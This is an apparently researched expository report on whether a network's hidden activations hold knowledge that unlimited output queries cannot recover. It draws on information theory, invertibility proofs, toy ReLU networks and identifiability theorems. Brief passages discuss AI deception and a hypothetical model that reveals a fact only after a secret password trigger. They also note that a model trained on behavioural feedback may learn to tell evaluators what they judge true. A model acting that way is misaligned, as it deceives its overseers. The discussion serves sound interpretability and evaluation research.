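# Whether Hidden Activations Carry Knowledge That Unlimited Output Queries Cannot Recover

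## Outputs, activations and what it means to recover knowledge

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate values called activations. Users normally see only the output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, also read the activations, and some report finding correct answers there that the network does not give when asked. A simple counterargument is that activations are functions of the input, so anyone who can feed a network unlimited inputs should be able to recover whatever its activations hold.

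The answer matters to both scientists and people who evaluate AI systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can query a model but cannot look inside it, so they miss anything that queries don't reveal. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what people could learn about protein folding from networks that predict protein structures.

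### One prompt, step by step

Most of the evidence concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Call the sequence x. The network replaces each token of x with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through L layers. Every layer keeps the old vector and adds two updates to it. For the first layer:

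h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. The term a₁ comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f₁ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_L are activations, one for each layer and each position in the text. Some papers call them "representations" or "hidden states"; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats "representations" and "activations" as synonyms. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 1,200 activations, or about 920,000 numbers, while the user gets back one token.

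The last step, the readout, uses only the final layer's activation at the final position. After a rescaling, the network multiplies it by a matrix U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = U h_L

The entries of z are the logits, one score per possible next token. With the GPT-2 dimensions that serve as the example in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), 768 numbers go in and 50,257 come out. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

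pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The operator chooses the temperature τ. Values close to zero give nearly all the probability to the top token, and higher values spread it out. A program then draws one token, appends it to x, and runs the whole computation again.

Some information is lost between the activations and the output token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the constant cannot be recovered from them. The sampled token carries far less information than the probabilities, at most 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257. But another run with a different x may reveal what the first run lost, and the argument for querying depends on the inquirer being able to change x.

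The earlier activations also differ in form from the last one. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a small correction for each layer of eight models so that U could read the intermediate vectors. With the correction, the model's final top token already ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers. Without it, U recovered almost nothing until the last layers, so the early layers held information about the final token in a form that U could not read directly.

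### What an inquirer can see

The most limited access to a model's outputs is a single answer to a single question. This reveals little about what the model knows, because rewording the question or sampling again may produce a different answer.

We can estimate the probabilities by sampling the answer many times, though rare answers take many draws to find. If a model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 draws, 1,000 draws have only about a 10% chance of including it.

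Logits remove that difficulty for anyone who already has a candidate answer, since multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, however small. They help less when the inquirer has no idea what the answer might be. Full logits also reveal a little about how the network is built. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to work out the length of h_L and, up to a linear transformation, the matrix U. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that some commercial services return only the top few logits or log probabilities, perhaps five, and that the number varies by provider.

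Activation access means seeing h₁ to h_L for any input the inquirer runs. The inquirer can then look for a fact at every layer and position, whether or not it reaches the output. Weight access means having the network's parameters. With these, the inquirer can compute any output or activation, alter activations mid-run, retrain the network, or use gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result.

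These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers use the labels inconsistently. *Diff Mining* counts access to logits as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both access to logits and viewing activations as grey-box, and reserves white-box for full access with gradients. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and configuration files but no model internals. It is safer to specify output access (text, samples or logits), activation access or weight access.

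### How many queries are unlimited?

An output query is one input the inquirer chooses, together with the output the model returns. "Unlimited" queries can mean three different things.

In the broadest sense, unlimited querying means trying every possible input. Models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so the set of inputs is finite, and the complete table of inputs and outputs is the model's input-output function. The table is too large to ever write out, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study a table of this kind, with a row for every prompt and columns for every continuation. They could not store even the part covering 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, which has 10¹³ entries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so they kept only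 some of those entries.

Computer scientists often mean a more modest number of queries, one that grows as a polynomial with the size of the problem. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that polynomially many logit queries are enough to build a close copy of a model's output probabilities, provided that mixtures of a small number of basic rows nearly reproduce the whole table. Samples alone would not be enough in general, because even very simple models with this property can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. The condition is a real restriction, since in the language model that Golowich and colleagues tested, the approximation improved with the number of basic rows much more slowly than the theorem requires.

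Money also limits how many outputs a laboratory can collect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models, and used only one wording of each question because of the expense. The cost depends heavily on what is being recovered, though. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final matrix of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

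### Recovering vectors or recovering facts

"Recover" is also ambiguous. It can mean reproducing the exact values of the activations, which output queries cannot do in general. For any invertible matrix M, replacing h_L with M h_L and U with U M⁻¹ changes the activations but leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel in the formula for the logits. Carlini and colleagues used a related symmetry to prove that queries cannot determine U exactly.

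Someone who wants to learn about the world has little reason to mind if a model's activations cannot be reconstructed from its outputs. Suppose a researcher can tell from the activations whether a chemical compound is toxic. Someone who gets the same verdicts by asking the model well-chosen questions has recovered the facts without seeing the activations. Recovering knowledge in this sense matters more here than reconstructing the activations. A person could also have a perfect copy of the activations and learn nothing from it because they cannot interpret it.

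A fact read from a model's activations may have come from the prompt rather than from the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting. They also separate what the model adds from what was already in the prompt. They trained a second model to reconstruct the input text from activations and partly succeeded, which shows that activations hold a good deal of the prompt. The inquirer already has this information, having written the prompt.

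### A working definition of knowledge

All this suggests defining knowledge relative to the inquirer. Here it means a fact that the inquirer lacks and could read, with limited computation, from what the model provides.

The inquirer's ignorance matters because knowledge is always hidden from someone in particular. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes "latent" to mean latent for whoever asks the questions. One of its examples shows why the definition limits the inquirer's computation. A drone streams its camera and LiDAR (laser range-finder) data to a human operator, who receives every data point but still cannot make out the shapes of the objects around the drone. The AI system on board may estimate them well. In a sense the operator already has the facts, just as anyone who sees the product of two enormous primes already has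 the primes. Without a limit on computation, the definition would count both as known and leave nothing to discover. Information that can be extracted within the limit is called usable information.

Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from epistemology to language models. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes, and another requires a true belief with a justification. In the paper's survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how often a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. They call knowledge hidden when a score from activations does this better than any score from outputs.

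*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers a model's beliefs from its outputs alone. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was screening for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that questioning can uncover something stable behind the individual answers. However, this report cannot define belief as a pattern in outputs, because a belief defined that way could never be missing from the outputs, and the definition alone would settle the report's question.

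### Two ways of reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from an activation h. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and predicts yes if the total passes a threshold. To train one, researchers run inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, through the model and adjust the weights until the sums separate the two groups. High accuracy on new examples shows that the fact is available in the activation but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it. Nor does it always show that the network computed the fact, because a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input and may have done part of the computation itself. For that reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for controls, such as training the same probe on random labels to see how much it can learn on its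 own. If a linear probe finds nothing, the fact may still be present at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

Probes find only what somebody thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and so might find something nobody was looking for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one recognisable thing, which they try to name by looking at the inputs that switch it on. The rebuilt activations lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, running on activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that these features do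 not consistently beat simple linear probes where labels exist.

### Three claims

"Activations carry knowledge that queries cannot recover" can now mean any of three things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

1. Some knowledge is unrecoverable even from all outputs. Here the inquirer holds the entire input-output function and still cannot obtain a fact that activations would give up. Experiments with a few thousand prompts cannot establish this. It takes a proof, or a network built so that some of its activations never affect any output.

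2. Some knowledge is recoverable only at impossible cost. Imagine a model that reveals a certain fact only after one particular 20-token password. The complete table contains the fact, but an inquirer who has to guess the password faces 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Support for this claim has to come from lower bounds on the number of queries, and from reasons to think that real models resemble the hard cases.

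3. Some knowledge is missed by today's questioning methods. This is the weakest claim and the easiest to test: compare a probe with the best available questions on the same facts. A better prompt could overturn any such result the following week. Training the model to answer honestly is no guaranteed remedy, since Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The system may learn instead to give the answers that its human evaluators would judge true.

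## The argument that querying recovers everything, and where it fails

If querying recovers everything, then no fact can be readable from a network's activations and yet missing from its complete set of outputs. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The input and the weights fix every activation. Writing x for the input and θ for the weights, each activation is h = g(x, θ), and chance plays no part.
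2. Unlimited queries yield the output for every possible input, which is the whole input-output function.
3. So nothing in the activations is beyond the inquirer.

Step 2 is true by the definition of "unlimited", however many queries it would take to cover every input. Repeated sampling accounts for any randomness in the outputs.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved, under one assumption, that the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They also questioned whether looking for grammar in activations made sense as science. The philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), thought that a robot with all the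 behaviour essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to implicit knowledge of the language, however different its mechanism. On Block's reading, Dummett thinks internal processing is relevant only through its effect on actual and potential behaviour. On that view, a complete record of potential behaviour would be enough to determine what a system knows.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI denies the conclusion in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), stating that black-box methods "cannot access knowledge the model holds internally but does not express". The strength of this claim depends on what "does not express" means. If it means that no input makes the model express the knowledge, the claim is almost true by definition, and the open question is whether such knowledge exists. If it means only that the model does not express the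 knowledge when asked directly, a different query might still bring it out.

### Activations hold no more than the input

The best support for the argument comes from information theory. Let T be something that varies from input to input, such as whether a certain word is a noun. Shannon measured the uncertainty about T by its entropy, and the information that X carries about T by how much X reduces that uncertainty:

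H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

The data-processing inequality states that computing a function f of X never increases this quantity:

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Anyone who has X can work out f(X), so f(X) cannot narrow T down further than X does. For a network with known weights, the activations are a function of the input, so they hold at most as much information about T as the input does.

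The activations could hold less information than the sentence if two different sentences led to the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this never happens. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so a coincidence seemed extremely unlikely. If every sentence has different activations, one can in principle run BERT backwards and recover the sentence from them. The inequality then applies in both directions, so the two amounts of information are equal.

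Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and most later chatbots. (BERT has a different design, so the theorem doesn't cover it.) The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and measures the squared distance between their final activations at the last position:

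D(θ) = ‖h_L(s; θ) − h_L(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide if D(θ) = 0. Every component of the network is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. For prompts that differ in their last token, they switch off everything except that token's starting vector and position. For prompts that differ only earlier, they set an attention block to bring in the first token that differs. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of starting at weights where the prompts collide is zero.

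After any finite number of steps of training by gradient descent, the probability of a collision is still zero. Each step is a real-analytic map that almost everywhere only stretches or bends the space of weights, so it cannot squeeze a region with volume onto a set without any. This rules out collisions "almost surely", which leaves room for exceptions. For example, deliberately giving two tokens the same starting vector causes a collision.

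The theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so tests on actual models also matter. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared the last-position activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there either, nor when they rounded the weights to 8 or even 4 bits. The tests support the proof but can't replace it, because they cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

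The same group also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that turns activations back into text. The activation at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. In the worst case, the number of trials is the prompt length times the vocabulary size, but SIPIT shortens the search by using gradients to choose likely candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method that recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. SIPIT recovered all prompts of the same kind.

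Both methods need the model's weights, because checking a candidate requires running the model and examining its internals. Someone with only output access could not use either method.

Li and colleagues found that some successful readings of activations reveal nothing beyond what asking the model directly would. They tested methods that use a second language model to put the first model's activations into words, on questions such as which currency a country uses. When Llama 3.1 8B served as both models, the better method averaged 64% correct, the same as when Llama was just given the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the better method averaged 61%, compared with 68% for asking directly.

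### The missing premise

These results all take the weights as given. The data-processing inequality compares X with f(X) for an observer who knows f, but an inquirer who can only query the model does not. A prompt asking whether a compound is toxic contains the compound's name and no hint of the answer. If the model has the answer, it comes from the weights, which store what the model learned in training. Running the prompt brings that information into the activations. The inquirer may therefore learn something from the activations that is not in the input, without violating the inequality.

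We can write down what the argument needs. Let T now be a fact that depends on the weights, let F be the complete table of outputs, and let R be the complete table of activations for the same inputs. Someone with activation access sees both tables, and the information in them splits into two parts:

I(T; R, F) = I(T; F) + I(T; R | F)

The last term measures what the activations add for someone who already has every output. It is zero for every T only if the outputs determine the activations. The premises establish only that the input and the weights determine the activations. That can be true even when the outputs do not determine them, as two very small networks show.

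Each network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and adds them to get s = x₁ + x₂. Both use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Network A: output = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

Network B: output = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

| x₁, x₂ | s | A: ReLU(s) | A: ReLU(s − 1) | B: ReLU(1 − s) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
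| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks compute OR, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1. A's second hidden unit computes AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. B's only hidden unit is 0 both when s = 1 and when s = 2. AND has different values in those two cases, so no linear probe or other function of that unit can recover it.

Four queries cover every possible input. Someone who starts with even odds on A and B still has even odds after all four, so the outputs provide zero bits of information about whether the network computes AND. The activations on the input (1, 1) provide the one bit needed to tell. Negative inputs would also distinguish the networks, since at s = −1 network A returns 0 and B returns −1, but these networks accept only bits, just as a language model accepts only tokens.

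### A complete record of behaviour

The two-bit networks logically refute the argument, but losing AND matters little. Larger cases better show what a complete record of behaviour leaves out.

Block's machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, and Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next sentence. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it produces is one that a programmer thought of earlier. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

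Someone with unlimited queries ends up with something very like Block's machine. The completed table gives the original system's reply to every input, but it contains none of the steps that produced those replies, including any reasoning the system did.

Philosophers have disputed what the example proves about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, without appeal to its internal processes. Block's claim requires only that the machine be possible in principle, even if nobody could ever build it.

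Someone who wants facts loses less than the example suggests. Block describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that Jones is intelligent. A student who wrote down the moves would still have a record of excellent chess. Similarly, a table that correctly classifies every compound is useful whether or not anything inside the system understood chemistry. But the table omits the method for classifying compounds, just as the record omits the method for choosing moves, which the student might have wanted to use in another game.

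*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose entire input-output function and hidden activations can be seen directly. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture of its complete input-output function. Each hidden neuron's values across all pixels also form a picture.

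One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from 15 at a time, with no particular target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull's pixels. The two skulls look identical.

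The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues say the bred network "knows" that its skull is symmetric, meaning that its weights encode the pattern once and reuse it for both sides, whereas the trained network computes each side separately.

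They also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas changes to weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They chose the examples that showed each network at its best and published the full set. They also checked whether the trained network might be orderly in another coordinate system, but found no such order using either an alternative set of features or changes along random directions in weight space.

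The symmetry is visible in the picture, but queries reveal much less about how the skull can vary. Each query returns one pixel of one fixed skull, and no pixel shows that a small change to one weight would open the mouth. This is closer than AND to knowledge someone might want, because it concerns what skulls and faces can look like. However, Kumar and colleagues had to change the weights to find it, which takes more than reading activations. Their networks are also tiny, and they only hypothesize that the finding extends to language models.

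Training a copy of a model on its outputs may not reproduce the model's activations. The trained skull network is such a copy, made from the original's full input-output function and with the same layout, but its activations were nothing like the original's. This weakens another defense of the argument, which is to read the copy's activations instead of the model's.

### Is anything lost that deserves the name knowledge?

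A defender can grant all this and reply that the inquirer has lost nothing worth having. Anyone who has x₁ and x₂ can compute AND unaided, so an inquirer who cannot see the AND unit in network A is no worse off. This is correct. If knowledge means a fact that the inquirer lacks, AND was never knowledge, and the example reveals a fact about the network's workings that its outputs do not determine.

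The reply fails when a hidden unit depends on something the network learned. For example, network A could have a third hidden unit with the value c·s, where training has set c to 1 if a certain compound is toxic and to 0 if it isn't. If this unit has zero weight in the output, the network still computes OR, so no number of queries reveals anything about the compound. The inquirer cannot derive its toxicity from the two input bits either. But on the input (1, 1) the unit is 2 if the compound is toxic and 0 if it isn't, so someone who knew what the unit stood for could read off the answer.

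The defender may object that something that never affects an output shouldn't be called knowledge. Dummett's view, as Block reads it, leads to the same conclusion. The way networks are trained also helps the defender's case. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only when a small change to it would affect the training loss, which depends on the outputs. While the third unit's outgoing weight is zero and the unit has no other route to the output, the weights leading into it receive no gradient, so training could not have stored the fact there in that state. The fact would have to be left over from when the unit was still connected. Large stores of knowledge that never affects an output are therefore unlikely in a network shaped by training alone, although someone could deliberately build a network that contains them.

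But the objection conflates activations that affect no output with activations that the outputs fail to reveal. The AND unit in network A does affect an output, since removing it changes the network's result on the input (1, 1) from 1 to 2. Yet the complete table of outputs is not enough to establish that the unit exists, because network B produces the same table without it.

The defender could count a fact as knowledge only if some output would have been different had the fact been different. The compound's toxicity fails this stricter test, because the outputs are the same for either value of c. Any fact that passes affects the input-output function, so an inquirer with unlimited queries and computing power could in principle find it. But this conclusion follows from the new definition of knowledge and no longer depends on the premise that activations are functions of the input. The definition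 also implies, awkwardly, that the toxicologist would read a true and useful fact from a network that did not contain it.

The tightened test is probably easy to pass for most facts in most language models. A model can be asked about almost anything, and a fact that training wrote into the weights must have affected some output at the time. The more pressing problem is that a fact's trace in the outputs may be far too hard to decode.

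### Usable information

Shannon's measure of information does not account for the difficulty of decoding. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for usable information that includes this difficulty.

Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Each method f takes the data x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best method in V:

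H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information that X carries about Y is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means that the observer sees no data. V must also let the observer ignore X and make the same prediction every time, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's information. Removing methods from V never lowers the uncertainty H_V, and raises it when the remaining methods predict less well.

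Processing data can increase the usable information in it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, X is a text encrypted with the RSA cipher, t is decryption, and Y is a label that depends on the text's meaning. For an observer who can analyse language but cannot break the cipher, the usable information I_V(X → Y) is about zero, while I_V(t(X) → Y) is well above zero. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a feature computed from the data creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable.

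The two-bit networks show the same effect in exact numbers. Let the target be XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and let all four inputs be equally likely. Let V contain only linear probes that convert a weighted sum of their inputs, plus a constant, into a probability.

| What the observer sees | Shannon information about XOR | Usable information about XOR |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
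| A's two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B's hidden unit | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| The output alone | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| x₁, x₂ and the output | 1 bit | 1 bit |

No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ separates the XOR cases, so this observer can do no better than predict 50% every time. In network A, however, XOR equals ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), a weighted sum of the hidden units. A's first layer has made one bit of previously unusable information usable.

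The last row of the table supports the defender. XOR also equals 2·OR − x₁ − x₂, so an observer who combines the input with the network's output does as well as one who reads the activations. Outputs are also processed inputs, so querying a model is another way to obtain usable information. To justify reading activations, one must show that they provide more usable information than the input combined with whatever outputs the inquirer can collect, not just more than the raw input.

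For two-bit inputs, the output happens to supply everything that was missing, because linear combinations of a constant, x₁, x₂ and OR give every function on the four possible inputs. This no longer holds for longer inputs. With 20 bits, a constant, the input bits and one output span at most 22 dimensions, while the space of all functions has 1,048,576. A hidden layer of 768 units can add up to 768 more dimensions in a single run. The inquirer can respond with more queries on other inputs.

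Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same issue in their own experiments. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. In six of the languages, the estimated amount of information about parts of speech was lower for BERT. The true amount cannot be lower, because each BERT activation identifies its word and so determines the fastText vector. The information was harder to extract from BERT with the training data available. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should find a way to define ease of extraction.

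Two members of that group, Pimentel and Cotterell, then proposed one in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). Shannon's measure assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities. They instead consider an observer who starts with some beliefs and updates them on a limited number of labelled examples. Processing can help this observer, and more data can hurt. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors led their probes to overfit, learning accidents of the training examples and predicting worse than they would have without the vectors. The usable information of Xu and colleagues cannot capture this, because it depends on which methods the observer may use but not on how many examples the observer has.

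A more recent proposal, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), defines epiplexity as what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and separates it from content that merely looks random to that observer. The output of a pseudorandom number generator counts as random-looking, even though a short program produces all of it. On this account, too, deterministic computation can create information for a limited observer.

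All these measures depend on the observer, and a stronger observer may find nothing hidden in data that a weaker one cannot decode. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under suitable conditions, their measure approaches Shannon's as the number of labelled examples grows. They write that with unlimited data and computing power, there would be no point in using pre-trained functions.

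## When outputs do reveal the internal workings

The argument that querying recovers everything works only if the outputs determine the activations. This fails for the two-bit networks, but mathematicians have proved that it holds for large families of networks. They call a network identifiable if its input-output function determines its weights, up to changes that make no difference to the outputs. Someone who works out the weights of an identifiable network can run it on any input, read every activation and train any probe, just like someone with weight access.

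### The first theorems

Consider a network with one hidden layer of units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. For a single input t, its output is

f(t) = λ + Σₚ λₚ tanh(ωₚt + θₚ)

Reordering the units leaves f unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of λₚ, ωₚ and θₚ together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that no other changes do so as long as the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer units computes the same function. *For neural networks, function determines form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1992) proves a similar theorem for recurrent networks, in which the units' values feed back into the network over time.

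Reordering the units or reversing a unit's sign doesn't affect what a probe can read. Reordering shuffles the numbers in the activation vector, and a sign reversal multiplies one of them by −1. A linear probe can compensate by making the same change to its weights. For these networks, the outputs therefore determine everything an inquirer could want to learn from the activations.

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced the same result for tanh networks with any number of layers. For these networks, the outputs also determine the number of layers and units. The proof, given in Fefferman (1994), *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, uses complex numbers as inputs. Queries can only use real inputs, but the function is smooth enough that its values at real inputs determine its values at complex ones.

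Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, trace Fefferman's result to the poles of the function, the complex inputs where it becomes infinite. A simple case shows why poles are so informative. The function tanh(z) has poles at z = iπ(k + ½) for every whole number k, so a unit tanh(ωt + θ) has them at

t = (iπ(k + ½) − θ)/ω

These points form a vertical row in the complex plane. Their spacing is π/|ω|, which gives ω up to sign, and their horizontal position is −θ/ω, which then gives θ. A unit in the second layer has inputs that become infinite at these points, so its own poles crowd around each of them, and this crowding shows which layer the unit belongs to.

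Fefferman had to assume that the weights were generic, meaning free of certain special coincidences. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) settled the question for tanh and a family of similar functions without that assumption. The proof still requires every unit to have some path to the output and the function to be known on its whole domain. The paper gives no procedure for finding the weights.

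They also show that the choice of activation function matters. The clipped function ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)) satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

Two or more units can therefore replace one without changing the output. With this activation function, even unlimited real-valued queries cannot reveal how many units a network has.

### Reading weights from bends

ReLU is not smooth, so the argument from poles does not apply to it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used its sharp corner instead. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit ReLU(w·x + b) with outgoing weight a is on where w·x + b is positive and off where it is negative. The boundary, w·x + b = 0, is a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. A small input step δ changes the output through this unit by a(w·δ) where the unit is on and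 by zero where it is off. The output therefore bends at the hyperplane, where its slope jumps by a·w.

An inquirer can find and use the bends as follows:

1. Query points along a long line through the input space. Wherever three neighbouring points do not lie on one straight stretch of the output, query more closely around them until the bend is located.
2. Query along many short lines near that bend, find the bend on each, and fit a hyperplane through them.
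3. Check points on the same hyperplane far away. If the output bends there too, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer unit. The boundary of a deeper unit changes direction wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one.
4. Read w and b from the equation of the hyperplane. Multiplying the equation by any nonzero number describes the same hyperplane, so this gives the weights up to sign and scale.
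5. For deeper units, measure how sharply a boundary turns where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. The turn gives the weight between the two units, and this step also settles the signs in the earlier layer.

The unknown scale is harmless because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, so the next layer's weights can absorb the factor c. The sign matters more because it determines on which side of the hyperplane the unit is active.

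Rolnick and Körding proved that, under two conditions, the boundaries determine the whole architecture and the weights of every hidden layer for all but a measure-zero set of networks. Every switch of a unit must visibly bend the output, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross. These conditions exclude more than rare coincidences, because a positive-measure set of ReLU networks has further symmetries that outputs cannot resolve. In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

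### Networks A and B with real inputs

Network A computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) and network B computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂. They agree on all four pairs of bits. If the inputs can be any real numbers, any query with s below 0 distinguishes them, because A returns 0 and B returns s. Both return s between 0 and 1, and both return 1 above that. A therefore bends along two lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, and B bends only along the second.

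The inquirer might now conclude that the network with two bends computes AND. But consider a third network:

Network C: output = 1 + ReLU(−s) − ReLU(1 − s)

When s is below 0, C outputs 1 − s − (1 − s) = 0. It outputs s when s is between 0 and 1, and 1 when s is above 1, so it agrees with A on every real input. Yet both of C's hidden units are 0 when s = 1 and when s = 2, so no probe can read AND from them. Queries with real inputs can rule out B, but no query can distinguish A from C.

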